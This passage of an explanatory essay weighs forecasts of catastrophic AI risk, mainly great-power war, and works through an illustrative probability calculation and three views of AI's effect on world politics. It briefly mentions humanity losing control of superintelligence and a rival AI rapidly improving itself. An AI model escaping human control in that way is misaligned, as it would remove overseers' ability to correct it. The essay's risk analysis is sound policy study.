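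Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that AI would kill at least 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 12 percent among AI specialists and about 2 percent among superforecasters. This disagreement is mainly about AI itself, since both groups could consult the same history of wars and disasters.

### The missing forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey covered the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people, both from any cause and as a direct result of AI. It also covered smaller AI disasters, cybercrime and democratic decline in the largest economies. A nuclear war that started because leaders feared a rival's AI might not count as a direct result of AI, so the question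 about direct results could miss much of the danger.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Professional forecasters estimate whether measures to build trust between governments would succeed as AI enters nuclear command systems. The estimates could help diplomats choose between proposals, but they do not give the chance of war.

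No published forecast appears to compare the chance of a major war or societal collapse under fast and slow AI progress. A useful survey might ask for the probability of a war between nuclear powers by 2040 in each case. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) argue in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* that forecasting can help people understand and manage escalation, and this comparison would be a good place to try it.

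Even then, a higher chance of war under fast progress would not prove that AI was the cause. Governments might speed up AI because they already expected a war. The survey would need a separate question about what would happen if AI advanced faster and international relations stayed the same.

### An illustrative calculation

Without such a forecast, a calculation with invented numbers can at least show which uncertainties matter most. It covers one route to permanent ruin, a war between major powers within the next 30 years:

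| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a war starts | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that it becomes catastrophic if it starts | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Chance of no recovery if it is catastrophic | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| All three together | 0.00025% | 0.015% | 0.9% |

The high result is 3,600 times the low one. Varying only the chance of war, with the other numbers at their middle values, gives 0.0075 to 0.03 percent. Varying only the chance of a catastrophic war gives 0.005 to 0.045 percent. Varying only the chance of no recovery gives 0.0015 to 0.15 percent, a hundredfold difference. This last range is the widest because there have been many wars but no worldwide industrial collapse.

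Halving any of the three chances halves the total risk, so recovery is not necessarily the best place to act just because it is highly uncertain. Governments know more about preventing wars than about rebuilding civilisation, and preventing a war also saves the people who would have died in it, whether or not the survivors would have recovered.

The middle value can also understate the risk. If the low, middle and high chances of no recovery are equally plausible, their average is 3.7 percent, nearly four times the middle value. Someone who thinks permanent ruin is very unlikely can still have good reason to worry about it, because a small chance of being badly wrong accounts for most of the average.

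AI's overall effect is harder to estimate than its effect on any single step. If AI could halve or double the chance of each of the three steps, the overall chance could fall to an eighth of its original value or rise to eight times that value. The calculation also leaves out a permanent dictatorship that takes power without a war.

Adding together the risks from separate mechanisms, such as preventive attack, false warnings and cyberattacks, can overstate the total risk. Suppose five mechanisms each have a 10 percent chance of causing a major war. Adding them gives 50 percent, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one causes a war is 41 percent. If all five are dangerous only in the same crisis over Taiwan, the chance could be as low as 10 percent.

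One risk from AI can also make another worse. A false warning of attack that officers would dismiss in a calm year might start a war after a cyberattack had cut their communications. Some uses of AI reduce the danger, so an estimate that counts only the harms will be too high.

### What each view needs to be true

People who disagree about the overall risk mostly disagree about how quickly AI will change the world and how governments will respond. FAS describes a "mirage" view, in which AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and premature use. Three other positions bear more directly on war and collapse:

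| View | What it expects | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology | Serious but manageable harm as AI spreads over decades | Institutions adopt AI slowly enough to correct their mistakes, even when they face a rival |
| AI will calm world politics | More wealth, better information and more reliable agreements | Countries share the gains, and rivals trust the systems that advise and monitor them |
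| A race is a grave danger | A higher risk of war and of losing control of AI | Leaders believe that a lead could be decisive, and competition weakens safety faster than research improves it |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them. Inventions can come quickly, but hospitals, courts and power companies change slowly because their mistakes can do serious harm and the law holds them responsible. They recommend building resilience to many kinds of failure over trying to stop one imagined superintelligence.

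This view is mainly about how quickly organisations adopt AI, so better models alone do not refute it. War is harder for the view to account for, because armies can adopt new technology quickly. Ukraine and Russia transformed their armies with drones within a few years, and the United States used AI to screen data during its attack on Iran. An army that expects to lose has much less reason than a hospital to wait for careful testing. People who hold this view can still think AI is harmful. FAS lists automation bias and the spread of dangerous abilities to more people among the risks they take seriously.

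Rendall and colleagues summarise the case that AI could calm world politics, although they do not rely on it. Economic growth might ease tensions and encourage more liberal government, and scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict. The scarcity argument is most convincing for disputes over oil, food or water. It is less convincing for disputes over Taiwan or Jerusalem, which AI cannot duplicate, or for rivalry over which country leads the world. Wealth would also have to arrive before the competition to control it led to war.

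Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. Either country could lose, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Their argument does not depend on a preventive war being likely. They doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

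The speed of progress is therefore central to the disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. AI researchers may know little about how long it takes to build factories or change laws, so their answers are better evidence about the technology than about the economy.

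AI may also change some fields faster than others. If it changed cyberattacks and warfare within a few years but took decades to make most people richer, the dangers of a race would arrive well before the wealth that might ease it. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and offices, and Rendall and colleagues could also be right about armies.
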